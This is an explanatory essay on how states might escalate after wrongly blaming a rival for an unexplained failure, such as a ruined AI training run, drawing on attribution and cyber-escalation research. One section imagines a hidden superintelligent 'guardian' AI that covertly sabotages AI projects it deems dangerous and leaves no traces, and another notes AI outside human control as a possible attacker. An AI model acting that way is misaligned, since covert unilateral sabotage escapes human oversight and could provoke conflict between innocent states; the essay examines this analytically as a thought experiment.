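# When states blame a rival for a failure they cannot explain: escalation risk and the case of AI projects

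## What an unexplained failure is, and how it could lead to conflict

An unexplained failure is a breakdown in an important program that the program's owner cannot explain by the time it has to decide how to respond. The program may be a missile, a centrifuge plant, a spacecraft or the training of a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. The cause may be a bad part, a software fault or sabotage, and a government with a strong rival is likely to consider sabotage before its engineers have finished investigating. If the government blames a rival that did nothing and acts on that belief, the two states can come into conflict over an accident.

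Suppose two rival states, Ardia and Belmark, are each training an AI model. Their governments have staked a great deal on these models. A training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for months to produce one model. In the ninth week of Ardia's run, the model's test results collapse, and they collapse again each time Ardia restarts from a saved copy. Later that month, Belmark finds that its own saved copies are corrupt, and its run ends too. Both governments order inquiries. The investigators find a few failing memory chips, some unexplained log entries, and no intruder. Neither inquiry identifies a cause, and neither government announces its loss. Suppose also that both states are innocent, and that either unrelated faults caused the failures or a third party sabotaged both runs.

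For this to become a conflict that starts with Ardia, five things have to be true in turn:

1. The failure stays unexplained until Ardia's government has to decide what to do about it.
2. The government suspects that somebody caused the failure on purpose.
3. It settles on Belmark as the culprit, with enough confidence to act. This step is attribution: deciding whether an event was an attack and, if so, who was responsible.
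4. It responds with escalation, that is, with a step that raises the intensity or widens the scope of the conflict.
5. Belmark, which knows that it did nothing, takes the step for an unprovoked attack and answers in kind.

If any of these conditions is false, the episode ends in a lost run and some bad feeling. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last four held half the time, given the ones before it. Then one unexplained failure in sixteen would end in a conflict between innocent parties. No real figures exist, and the conditions are not independent, since a political crisis would make several of them more likely at once.

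### What has to go wrong

According to *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the question of responsibility generally comes up once people know that something malicious has happened. Ardia does not know whether its failure was malicious. Finding no intruder does not rule out an attack, because *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) points out that attackers can disguise an attack as an accident or as incompetence. Ardia would see clean logs after either a hardware fault or very good sabotage.

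Suspicion therefore has to come from something other than the evidence the failure leaves behind. Technical signs of a break-in usually prompt an investigation, but *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) notes that geopolitical context or even intuition sometimes does so first. For AI projects, that context includes strong reasons to suspect a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI development, with measures ranging from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres, and says this may be the default outcome. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is the dominant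 equilibrium of the one-shot version, although both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated. These are arguments about incentives, not evidence that sabotage has occurred. Even so, an Ardian adviser who has absorbed them will start out thinking it fairly likely that Belmark had a hand in the loss.

People inside the project may also encourage the state to blame a rival. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton argues that a state that fears for its nuclear weapons and the systems that command them will tend to read ambiguous signs in the worst light, above all in a crisis. He also argues that operators who would otherwise have to answer for a malfunction have a motive to call it a cyberattack, and that merely believing an opponent has very sophisticated cyber capabilities could lead a state to conclude, wrongly, that an attack was under way. A training cluster is very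 different from a nuclear command system, but an engineer who has just lost the nation's largest model has much the same motive to blame a cyberattack.

Even so, a government that believes it was sabotaged may not yet believe that Belmark did it. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, and expect uncertainty to grow as an inquiry moves from the technical question of how something happened to the political one of who wanted it and why. Investigators usually reach a better answer with more time, but Acton argues that they lack that time in a crisis, and that a government in the middle of a confrontation may feel it has to assume its adversary is the culprit. Investigators' tools can also fail. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to analyse a breach of its systems in July 2026, it started with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work.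 The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the providers could not tell an attack from the response to one. Hugging Face did the analysis with an open-source Chinese model instead. A government with its own models would find such an analysis easier, but would probably still need time to complete it.

The victim must then decide whether to respond. In the game that Edwards and colleagues analyse, an uncertain victim weighs the gain from blaming a culprit whom blame can hurt, the loss from blaming one whom it cannot, and the loss from staying silent. The greater the loss from silence, the less confidence the victim needs before it blames someone. Here secrecy helps for once. Newspapers in Ardia don't know about the training run, so they aren't demanding revenge, and the government can wait for better evidence or do nothing.

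If Ardia does strike, perhaps by quietly disabling a Belmark data centre, Belmark may not know that Ardia ever lost a run, and so may see no reason for the attack. Edwards and colleagues hold that an accident or a mischievous third party can undermine peace between two players only if the injured state has grounds to blame the other, and the other, once attacked, has grounds to strike back. A telephone call might stop the sequence at this point. In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod (2022) argues that working communication channels may be the most important preparation. He gives the example of the United States and China, which agreed on a defence hotline in 2008. In 2017 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff was still asking for a link that both sides could use in a crisis. The two governments have at least made a start on AI. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research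 institute, their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### Three errors of attribution

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three mistakes a government can make about an attack and gives a real example of each.

- A false alarm is an accident or natural event taken for an attack. Baliga and colleagues use the term for any attack perceived where none occurred, and their example is a drill: in 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI of an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be the work of hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to imitate Russians.
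- A detection failure is an attack taken for an accident or not noticed at all. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineering, among other things.
- A misidentification is a real attack blamed on the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the intruders were teenagers.

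Misattribution covers both false alarms and misidentifications, since in each an innocent party gets the blame. If Ardia blames Belmark for a failed run, that is a false alarm if bad memory chips caused the failure and a misidentification if a third party spoiled the run. Belmark suffers equally in either case and cannot tell which mistake Ardia has made.

A third party may want this result. In a false flag operation, the attacker pretends to be another real actor, and any retaliation then falls on that actor, as Tim Maurer explains in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Baliga and colleagues show with a formal model that the more aggressive one party seems, the less suspicion falls on everyone else. A third party can therefore rely on Belmark's reputation to divert suspicion, without forging any evidence.

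Nuclear deterrence avoids most of this. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists clear attribution as one reason deterrence works, because the victim of a nuclear attack knows who launched it and can retaliate against the right country. Early-warning systems have also produced false alarms, but Acton observes that the mistake becomes clear when no missiles arrive. Nothing comparable will happen in the next half hour to clear Belmark of suspected sabotage, so the suspicion can persist.

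### Why neither side can prove its case

Suppose Ardia wants to convince its allies, or Belmark itself, that Belmark caused the failure. Its evidence would be training logs, records of hardware faults and a description of its network defences. Publishing these would reveal how the model works, how many chips the project has and where its security is weak. Ardia's own investigators also could not establish from these records what caused the failure.

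Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call part of this predicament the disclosure dilemma. A state with private information about who has broken the rules may gain by releasing it, to incriminate someone else or clear itself. But the release can also hurt the state, because others change their behaviour in response to what they learn. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed both effects. The American photographs of Soviet missiles had enormous diplomatic force, but some months later the director of the CIA circulated an assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that fear of exposing sources and methods deters states from revealing what they know about other states' violations. They propose an international organisation that can receive such evidence in confidence and act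 on it, but Ardia and Belmark have no body that both would trust with their training logs.

So Ardia may accuse without showing its evidence, and people may then not believe it. Edwards and colleagues recall that outside experts doubted the American claim that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014 until more evidence came out, including some from the FBI.

Belmark is in a worse position, because it has to prove that it did not commit sabotage. A denial is weak evidence, since Belmark would also issue one if it were guilty. To offer stronger evidence, it would have to open the files of its cyber units and contractors, and Ardia could still suspect that some were missing. Belmark's best evidence is its own lost run, since a saboteur would be unlikely to wreck its own project. But revealing that loss would show Ardia how far Belmark has fallen behind, and Ardia might think the story was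 a cover. States have balked at disclosing much less. Carnegie and Carson write that when Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry, the Canadian government had a lot of information that could have helped to exonerate it but withheld much of it.

Even if Belmark did not cause the failure, it has probably spied on Ardia's project. A stable standoff between AI powers would require each side to see enough of the other's project, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and seeing into a secret program takes at least some spying. Acton warns that working out whether malware is meant to spy or to destroy can take longer than a crisis allows. If Ardia's investigators look hard enough, they may find malware in the cluster that Belmark put there only to spy. Belmark could not explain the malware without admitting to it, and the admission would not prove that the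 malware had only spied.

### The guardian as a thought experiment

One possible third party is a guardian, a hypothetical superintelligent AI that stops projects it judges dangerous to humanity. Such an AI would be far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. There is no evidence that one exists, but it would be an extreme case of the attribution problem. A guardian could be skilled enough to leave no traces, and no government might think to suspect it. It could also have reason to act against both rivals, repeatedly.

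A guardian's acts are called interdictions, which means deliberately stopping or spoiling a program from outside, by any means. A guardian is hidden if the states it acts on do not know it exists. It is open if they know of its existence and aims, whether or not it claims each act. An interdiction is claimed if whoever carried it out acknowledges it in a way others can verify.

If a hidden guardian ended both runs, Ardia will reach the wrong conclusion by considering only the explanations it knows of. Blaming Belmark would be a misidentification. Blaming bad memory chips would be a detection failure, but that mistake keeps the peace. With an open guardian, Ardia can count the true author among its suspects, but it may still suspect Belmark, which could have spoiled the run itself and left the guardian to take the blame. The guardian could remove that doubt by claiming the interdiction, provided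 Ardia believed the claim.

The danger depends on several questions that an invented case cannot settle. One is how often governments mistake failures for attacks. The operators Acton describes have a motive to do so, yet at Natanz the Iranians were under attack and blamed their own parts and engineers. Another is whether suspicion leads to retaliation. Acton leaves this open, since awareness of the uncertainty might soften a response while fear of a larger attack later might harden it, and Edwards and colleagues find that tolerating an attack is often rational. A third is whether attribution is corrected in time. In the 1998 case the truth about the teenagers came out, but Baliga and colleagues report that the United States had by then sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate. Published work does not seem to have directly addressed whether a guardian that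 acted openly would prevent the rivals' suspicions, so any answer has to be inferred from how states treat evidence and claims of responsibility from parties they do not trust.

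## The case that blaming the wrong state can lead to war

The argument that a mistaken accusation can lead to war starts with how leaders interpret each other. Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) draws fourteen hypotheses about this from diplomatic history and experimental psychology, and four apply to a government trying to explain a failed program. Leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. They see other states' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is, and fit too many separate events into one pattern. When another state's action hurts them, they tend to think the harm was intended. They also overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may fit other theories too.

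An Ardian minister with these habits would find it hard to believe that a few bad memory chips ruined the training run. Suppose he also has some unexplained log entries and a recent Belmark speech about winning the AI race. Sabotage would explain all of this, but so would a hardware fault together with ordinary rivalry, so he would be mistaken to treat it as confirmation of sabotage. Jervis gives an example of this mistake from 1940, when the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, although it was equally consistent with the invasion that followed.

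Suspicion of this kind can be reasonable. Jervis points out that leaders have to weigh how much harm each possible error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose Ardia thinks there is a one in ten chance that Belmark is a saboteur, and that ignoring a real saboteur would do twenty times as much harm as a needless quarrel. If a needless quarrel does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 2 units (0.1 × 20) from trusting Belmark and 0.9 units (0.9 × 1) from suspecting it. Ardia does better to suspect Belmark even though Belmark is probably innocent.

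Training and expectation also affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He also recalls that in November 1941 Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but Short was already worried about sabotage and took the warning to mean that. Ardia's security service, whose job is to look for saboteurs, might similarly mistake an unexplained failure for sabotage.

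The innocent state is likely to misread events as well. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) argues that leaders with peaceful intentions assume that others recognize those intentions. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the Chinese would not intervene, since they understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it must be unremittingly hostile. If Ardia struck Belmark over a failure that Belmark did not cause, Belmark's leaders could easily draw the same conclusion about Ardia.

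The evidence for this is broad but imprecise. Jervis offers historical cases and experiments, and says only that there "seem to be more cases" of exaggerated hostility than of the opposite. In 1988 he admitted that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how accurately friendly states see each other. His hypotheses also concern how leaders interpret another state's actions, whereas in a false alarm the other state has done nothing. However, a chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence says that people overestimate their own importance as a target of others' behaviour, and that they infer causes partly from events happening close together. Both habits would encourage a government to see an accident as an attack.

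In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) argues that misperception leads to war only under certain conditions and through intermediate steps, such as military overconfidence, conflict spirals and pre-emptive strikes. Jervis doubts that correcting leaders' errors would have prevented the Second World War, since both sides preferred fighting to making the necessary concessions. He also suspects that misjudged intentions were not crucial in July 1914, although he thinks the participants might well have held back had they known how long the fighting would last. His work is better evidence that leaders suspect too readily than that wrong suspicions cause wars.

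### Why spying can look like preparation for an attack

International-relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that the problem is especially severe in computer networks. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he reasons that a state has to break into a target's network in advance if it wants the option of a cyberattack, but also has reason to break into other states' networks if it wants the best possible defence. The state that discovers the intruder may therefore mistake a defensive measure for preparation for an attack.

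Governments do break into other states' computers for defence. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) gained access to computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. The agency learned the operators' past victims, future targets and tools. A Chinese investigator who found the Americans there would have had little reason to think they were acting in defence.

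How a government responds to such a discovery is harder to establish. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes the pessimists' evidence, which is that cyber aggression has ratcheted up over two decades. Its examples include Stuxnet, Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid and NotPetya, a Russian operation that caused havoc worldwide. States did carry out these attacks, so governments have good reason to take intrusions seriously, but the examples do not show a government attacking a rival it had wrongly blamed.

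### From a discovered intruder to the use of force

Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), apply the dilemma to a future crisis between the United States and China. They start from the fact that most powerful cyberattacks need long preparation inside the target's network, which the US military calls operational preparation of the environment. Code used for espionage preceded Stuxnet, and the attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 had carried out long reconnaissance first. There is some evidence that the Ukrainian operation began as espionage and only later became an attack. With Belmark as the intruder and Ardia as the target, Buchanan and Cunningham's pathway runs as follows:

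1. Months or years before any crisis, Belmark breaks into an important Ardian network, either to gather intelligence or to prepare an attack.
2. A political crisis begins, perhaps after two military aircraft collide.
3. Ardia expects spying and attacks, searches its networks more carefully and finds the intruder.
4. Ardia cannot tell what the intruder is for. Belmark has reason to keep quiet, because an explanation would help Ardia to remove it. A promise not to attack would also carry little weight, since Belmark could turn the same access from spying to sabotage.
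5. Ardia's leaders assume the worst.
6. They use force, in cyberspace or with conventional weapons, to prevent the attack they expect or to warn Belmark off.

Buchanan and Cunningham describe four mechanisms that could lead Ardia to use force after it discovers an intrusion. The most obvious is fear of military disadvantage. Leaders would rather investigate, expel the intruder and clean the network, but this takes time, and they may meanwhile lose a system they need in a war. This risk matters most to a weaker state, which may depend on a few vulnerable weapons to avoid defeat.

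The crisis also makes Ardia more likely to think badly of Belmark. If Belmark has just threatened Ardia over the aircraft, that threat seems to confirm that the intruder is there to attack. Ardia's leaders may even take the discovery as a sign that a conventional attack is imminent.

Emotion could make retaliation more or less likely. Buchanan and Cunningham draw on Rose McDermott's argument that cyber operations provoke fear, anger and surprise. Angry people take more risks and are more likely to retaliate, while frightened people are more likely to negotiate. Surprise matters most for a false alarm, because surprised people may be more likely to judge an operation deliberate rather than accidental.

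The last mechanism is uneven knowledge within a government. A network operator may recognise an intrusion as routine while a minister finds it alarming, and the operator may not be present when ministers decide. Senior officials can also describe cyber operations loosely. Buchanan and Cunningham quote a US deputy secretary of defence who spoke of "dropping cyberbombs" on the Islamic State, although the operations were fairly low-level.

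### What evidence supports the pathway

The United States and China have had no military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s, so Buchanan and Cunningham cannot observe the whole sequence. They instead study leaders' statements, official documents, military writings and the organisation of cyber forces, which provide good evidence for the beginning of the pathway. A 2010 Pentagon memorandum defined operational preparation, and a classified American directive from 2012, leaked by Snowden, told agencies to identify potential targets and maintain the means to attack them. The *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text from 2013, says that cyber surveillance and cyberattack work on essentially the same principles and that an operator can switch from one to the other by pressing a key. Both militaries therefore acknowledge the preparation in the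 first step, and the Chinese text describes the ambiguity that would trouble Ardia in the fourth.

Two American cases support the claim that leaders assume the worst. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of the intrusions known as Solar Sunrise, which were actually carried out by teenagers. Buchanan and Cunningham report that General John Campbell, who ran information operations for the Joint Staff, feared that the intruders could disrupt a military deployment at a time of tension with Iraq. In Moonlight Maze, a Russian penetration of unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999, the deputy secretary of defence told Congress in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The United States responded by breaking into Russian computers to gather more intelligence. Neither case led to war, and Buchanan and Cunningham note that Solar Sunrise happened outside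 a major crisis, without the time pressure their argument depends on.

They have no example of the last step, in which a state misreads an intrusion and then uses force, and they consider three other outcomes. Leaders who already have political or strategic reasons to escalate might use force because the intrusion adds to those reasons. Leaders might instead dismiss the threatened cyberattack as bluster. Or they might take the threat seriously but hold back because the stakes do not justify a war or because they would lose one. Studies that find little link between cyberattacks and escalation fit the two outcomes without force.

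The Chinese evidence is hard to interpret. Chinese military texts say that spying and preparation for attack are difficult to tell apart, but do not discuss the risk that an adversary might mistake one for the other and use force. The 2013 text says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to start a crisis or a war. This could mean that Chinese planners have considered the risk and found it small. Buchanan and Cunningham think it more likely that the planners have not considered it, and fear that China may therefore misread American intrusions and fail to see how its own could be misread. They admit that the Chinese sources are older and scarcer than the American ones.

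The American record shows that officials recognised a risk of escalation, but it does not show how large that risk was. The 2012 directive required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, including operations meant only to collect intelligence. The first Trump administration relaxed these controls in 2018, and US Cyber Command argued that its activities would not provoke retaliation amounting to armed conflict. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that in 2020 the United States had a dedicated cyber hotline to Russia but not to China.

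They conclude that the risk cannot be dismissed, but concede that the evidence does not clearly support the argument. They chose China and the United States because they thought the effect was most likely to appear there, so the lack of a clear result is some evidence against the argument. That evidence is fairly weak, because no crisis has tested the argument.

Buchanan and Cunningham's scenario also differs from a failed program in that the intruder really is from the rival state and the attack has not happened yet. Ardia has already lost its training run, so a strike to prevent that loss would come too late. Ardia could still want to punish Belmark, or to protect the next run or some military network. Any spying malware in the training cluster would prove only that Belmark had access, but Ardia's leaders might treat it as proof of sabotage.

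### Nuclear networks and third parties

Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* examines satellites, sensors and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, an adversary has good military reasons to spy on these systems or disable them. The state that depends on them may think the adversary is preparing to attack its nuclear weapons, and may feel pressure to use those weapons while it can.

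This is a form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state takes a step that it does not regard as escalatory but its opponent does. The standard scenario is a conventional war in which one side's operations damage or threaten the other's nuclear forces. Acton describes three further ways this can happen in cyber operations. The target may mistake espionage for an attack. Malware may accidentally spread from a conventional system to a nuclear one. Or the target may blame its opponent for a third party's operation.

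The danger follows from the way states have built these systems. In 1967, American officers suspected Soviet jamming after a solar storm disrupted their early-warning radars. No such mistake has led to the use of nuclear weapons, so the claim that one could rests on reasoning about incentives. In his 1988 article, Jervis accepted that vulnerable command systems could make striking first seem better than waiting, but he thought this would matter only if leaders believed war was almost unavoidable. He notes that even during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war at no more than 50 per cent.

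Acton's third-party route is a modern version of what nuclear strategists called catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a war between two powers. In the original version, a small nuclear state fires a weapon at one superpower and hopes that the victim will blame the other. A cyber operation could be a cheaper way to attempt the same thing. Chinese military texts that Buchanan and Cunningham read describe using false flags. Liu Yangyue, a Chinese scholar who generally worries little about cyber escalation, is more concerned about attribution. He cites Solar Sunrise and warns that a third party's intrusion could become "a fuse for an unintended crisis" if a state happened to discover it during a military mission.

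The third party could cause a war without wanting one. The Solar Sunrise teenagers broke in for amusement and prestige, yet parts of the US government began preparing a response before anyone knew who they were. A hidden guardian could likewise set Ardia against Belmark while trying to keep both safe. This example, too, supports the claim that a state could be wrongly suspected, but not the claim that war would follow.

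Powerful AI might make states more likely to blame the wrong state. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, suggests that AI could produce weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, and disinformation that hides who was responsible for an attack. It also warns that an AI outside human control could be a new kind of attacker that defence planning is not designed to consider. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not test them.

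### When the danger would be greatest

According to these arguments, the danger is greatest during an existing crisis, when the program seems vital, time is short and a rival has a known motive and the means to have caused the failure. A crisis raises the risk because leaders are already thinking about war and search their networks more closely, which makes them more likely to find something suspicious. This is plausible, but a crisis could also make leaders more careful. Jervis suggests that even an exaggerated fear of losing control can help keep states from the brink of war.

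The value of the program affects how much risk a government will accept. Jervis cites a psychological finding that most people would rather take a 20 per cent chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain, although the gamble loses $11 on average. He argues that a leader who has just suffered a limited loss might therefore risk a much larger one to recover it. Ardia's leaders might see attacking Belmark as a way to recover their position, because it could stop Belmark from gaining an advantage, even though it would not bring Ardia's model back. The evidence comes from people choosing between sums of money, so it may not apply to governments.

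A mathematical model points the same way. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study two parties that keep escalating until one concedes or disaster strikes. Conceding is worth 1, prevailing is worth 1 plus some extra gain, and disaster is worth nothing to either. Each party knows how large it expects its own gain to be but not its opponent's. A party whose expected gain is *x* holds out until the accumulated risk of disaster reaches

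$$\beta(x)=\int_{\underline{\theta}}^{x} z\,\lambda(z)\,dz,$$

where *θ* with a line under it is the smallest possible gain. The term *λ(z)* measures how likely an opponent is to have a gain of about *z*, given that it has not already conceded. Raising the possible gains makes both parties hold out longer and lowers the chance of peace. For example, if each party's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the formula implies an 87 per cent chance that somebody concedes before disaster. If the gain can be anything from 0 to 4, the chance falls to 69 per cent. The model begins with a confrontation already under way, so it supports the claim that valuable programs make conflicts harder to stop. It does not address whether a failed program would start one.

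Time pressure is more obvious in a military crisis than after a failed training run. An intruder in a command network might disable it within minutes, so leaders may feel they have to act before they can investigate. A ruined AI model creates no such deadline unless Ardia thinks Belmark is about to gain a decisive lead. Generous and colleagues argue that a lead of several months in AI could have great strategic value, and that fear of such a gap could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure. If Ardia's leaders believed this, they might think they had only weeks to respond to the failure.

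Having one obvious rival also removes a reason for caution. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that a government with several capable adversaries may hesitate to use force because it might punish the wrong one. They expect deliberate escalation to be less likely when a state faces several hostile states in cyberspace. In a race between two countries, Ardia might see only one plausible culprit and have no such reason to hesitate.

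## The case that states tolerate failures they cannot explain

By 2019 researchers had catalogued hundreds of hostile computer operations, and none had led to war, which suggests that such operations do not easily cause one. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) ask why in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*. They know of only two cases in which a state answered hacking with physical force: American drone strikes on the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Both targets were armed groups, not states, and had little power to hit back.

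### How often states have hit back

Much of the evidence comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began compiling in the early 2010s. The dataset covers only pairs of states (dyads) with an active rivalry. For each incident, it records the attacker, target, method and severity from public reports. Valeriano and Maness (2014) found in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* that only 20 of 126 active rivalries involved any cyber conflict in that period. A blog post on the same research, Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Spillover*, connects just three of 110 incidents to further international tensions.

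Most kinds of incident also had no statistically significant effect on how the rivals treated each other. A companion post on Duck of Minerva reports one exception. Relations worsened after denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. This surprised the researchers, because such attacks do little damage and soon end. One possible explanation is that everyone can see them, so the victim cannot easily pretend nothing happened. Ardia could easily pretend this, because its training run was secret.

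In a later study for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted retaliation in a larger edition of the dataset. Of its 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, only 89, or 33 per cent, drew a cyber response from the victim within a year. Fifty-four of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 of the other 35 were American counter-operations against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. Responses were usually no more severe than the original operation.

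This count leaves out responses such as sanctions and indictments, so victims may have responded in some of the other two-thirds of cases. After North Korea's attack on Sony, for example, the United States imposed sanctions. The count may also include some coincidences, since rivals that hack each other constantly will often do so within a year of being hacked. But neither problem would have caused the count to miss a war.

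Valeriano and Jensen think cyber operations can even replace more dangerous responses. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, denial-of-service attacks hit Turkish banks and government websites. They argue that temporarily shutting down a network is better than firing missiles at a Turkish base. If Ardia's leaders felt they had to do something about the lost run, a minor cyber operation would similarly let them act without starting a war.

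### What people choose in surveys and war games

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people react less strongly to a cyberattack than to a physical attack that does the same harm. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and had each read about an attack on an American power plant. The attack used cyber, conventional or nuclear means and caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*). The nine resulting scenarios allowed the researchers to change the means of attack while holding its effects constant.

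When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent of respondents supported airstrikes in retaliation for a cyberattack, 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider, who describe the results on the political science site Good Authority, suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, may find it less frightening than bombs, or may expect the culprit to be harder to identify. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that respondents often would not support even digital retaliation, many because they feared that the United States would suffer more in a long cyber conflict.

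The result shows a preference for weaker retaliation, but 42 per cent is still a lot of support for airstrikes. The respondents also knew that an attack had taken place, whereas Ardia's public would first have to accept that the failure was an attack. An earlier experiment comes closer to that problem. *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (Kreps and Das, 2017) found that American deaths greatly increased support for airstrikes compared with economic losses, and that agreement between the two main political parties about who was responsible also increased support, but by less. Public demand for force should be weaker in Ardia's case, because a lost training run kills nobody and the experts would not agree on a culprit.

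Ministers may not think like the public, so war games and surveys of specialists are useful too. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a simulated crisis in which players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In an accompanying survey of 800 people, 52 per cent chose de-escalation, 30 per cent minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent something more aggressive. Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* reports a similar reluctance to escalate across 277 war-game experiments with security practitioners, business people and students. *The cyber spiral*, a Stanford dissertation that surveyed experienced practitioners, found that they also saw cyber activity as less escalatory than traditional military activity.

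In 2019 Schneider described an "emerging consensus" among researchers that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory. She acknowledges in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option* that most participants in the experiments were American. An Ardian cabinet might react differently, particularly if it were less confident that it could survive a mistake.

### Why retaliating through computer networks is difficult

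Borghard and Lonergan explain the restraint by the limits of cyber operations. A victim that wants to retaliate in kind needs the same long preparation as any other attacker, and code written for its target. Stuxnet, for instance, worked against one model of industrial controller. The victim's access to the target may not last either. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that American cyber capabilities rarely last six months. Belmark may update its software, or find the intruder, just before Ardia wants to strike.

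Even a successful attack may do limited damage. Borghard and Lonergan compare the standard worst-case scenario, an attack on the electricity grid, with Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012. The long power cuts caused about 50 deaths. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut off 225,000 customers for several hours, with no reported deaths. Financial damage can be much larger. NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion, yet no victim treated it as an act of war. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, adds that victims may find attacks that do little damage easier to absorb.

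A cyber strike would also expose Ardia's malicious code to Belmark, which could then block it and might discover how Ardia got in. If Ardia was using the same access to follow Belmark's AI project, it would lose that source of intelligence when it most wanted to know how far Belmark had got. The remaining option is physical force, which Borghard and Lonergan expect only in rare circumstances, because a cyberattack seldom does enough harm to justify it.

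This last argument applies less well to a lost AI model. Borghard and Lonergan say that the effects of cyberattacks are usually temporary and reversible, except when an attack permanently destroys data that the victim has not backed up. If Ardia thinks Belmark sabotaged the model's saved copies, it will believe it has permanently lost months of work and a possible strategic lead. Ardia would then have less reason for restraint because the damage would no longer seem minor, although launching a cyberattack would still be difficult.

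### Why a government might wait or say nothing

Doubt about the culprit reduces what Ardia can expect to gain from retaliation. Suppose that punishing a guilty Belmark is worth *G* to Ardia, that striking an innocent Belmark costs it *L*, and that the probability of guilt is *p*. Compared with doing nothing, retaliation pays only if

$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the earlier example based on Jervis's argument, stopping a real saboteur was worth 20 and a needless quarrel did 1 unit of harm. Suspicion was therefore justified if the chance of guilt was above 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, so a one in ten chance was enough. A mistaken strike could do far more harm than a quarrel. If it did 20 units of harm, the threshold for striking would be 50 per cent, and if it did 80, the threshold would be 80 per cent. Ardia can therefore reasonably treat Belmark as a suspect,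 tighten its security and still decide not to attack. Better security helps against any saboteur, including one that a strike on the wrong state would leave free to try again.

Waiting may reduce the doubt about what caused a failure. Rid and Buchanan see attribution as a matter of degree. They argue that its quality depends on the skill, time and money a government commits, and that a government will commit more when the political stakes are higher. Schneider summarises their position as "Attribution is what states make of it". If they are right, the value of Ardia's lost model partly favours peace, because it gives the government a reason to investigate thoroughly. It could put its best investigators on the case for months, test rival explanations and ask its spies in Belmark what they know. Investigators might still not find an answer, because the engineers may not have kept the necessary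 logs.

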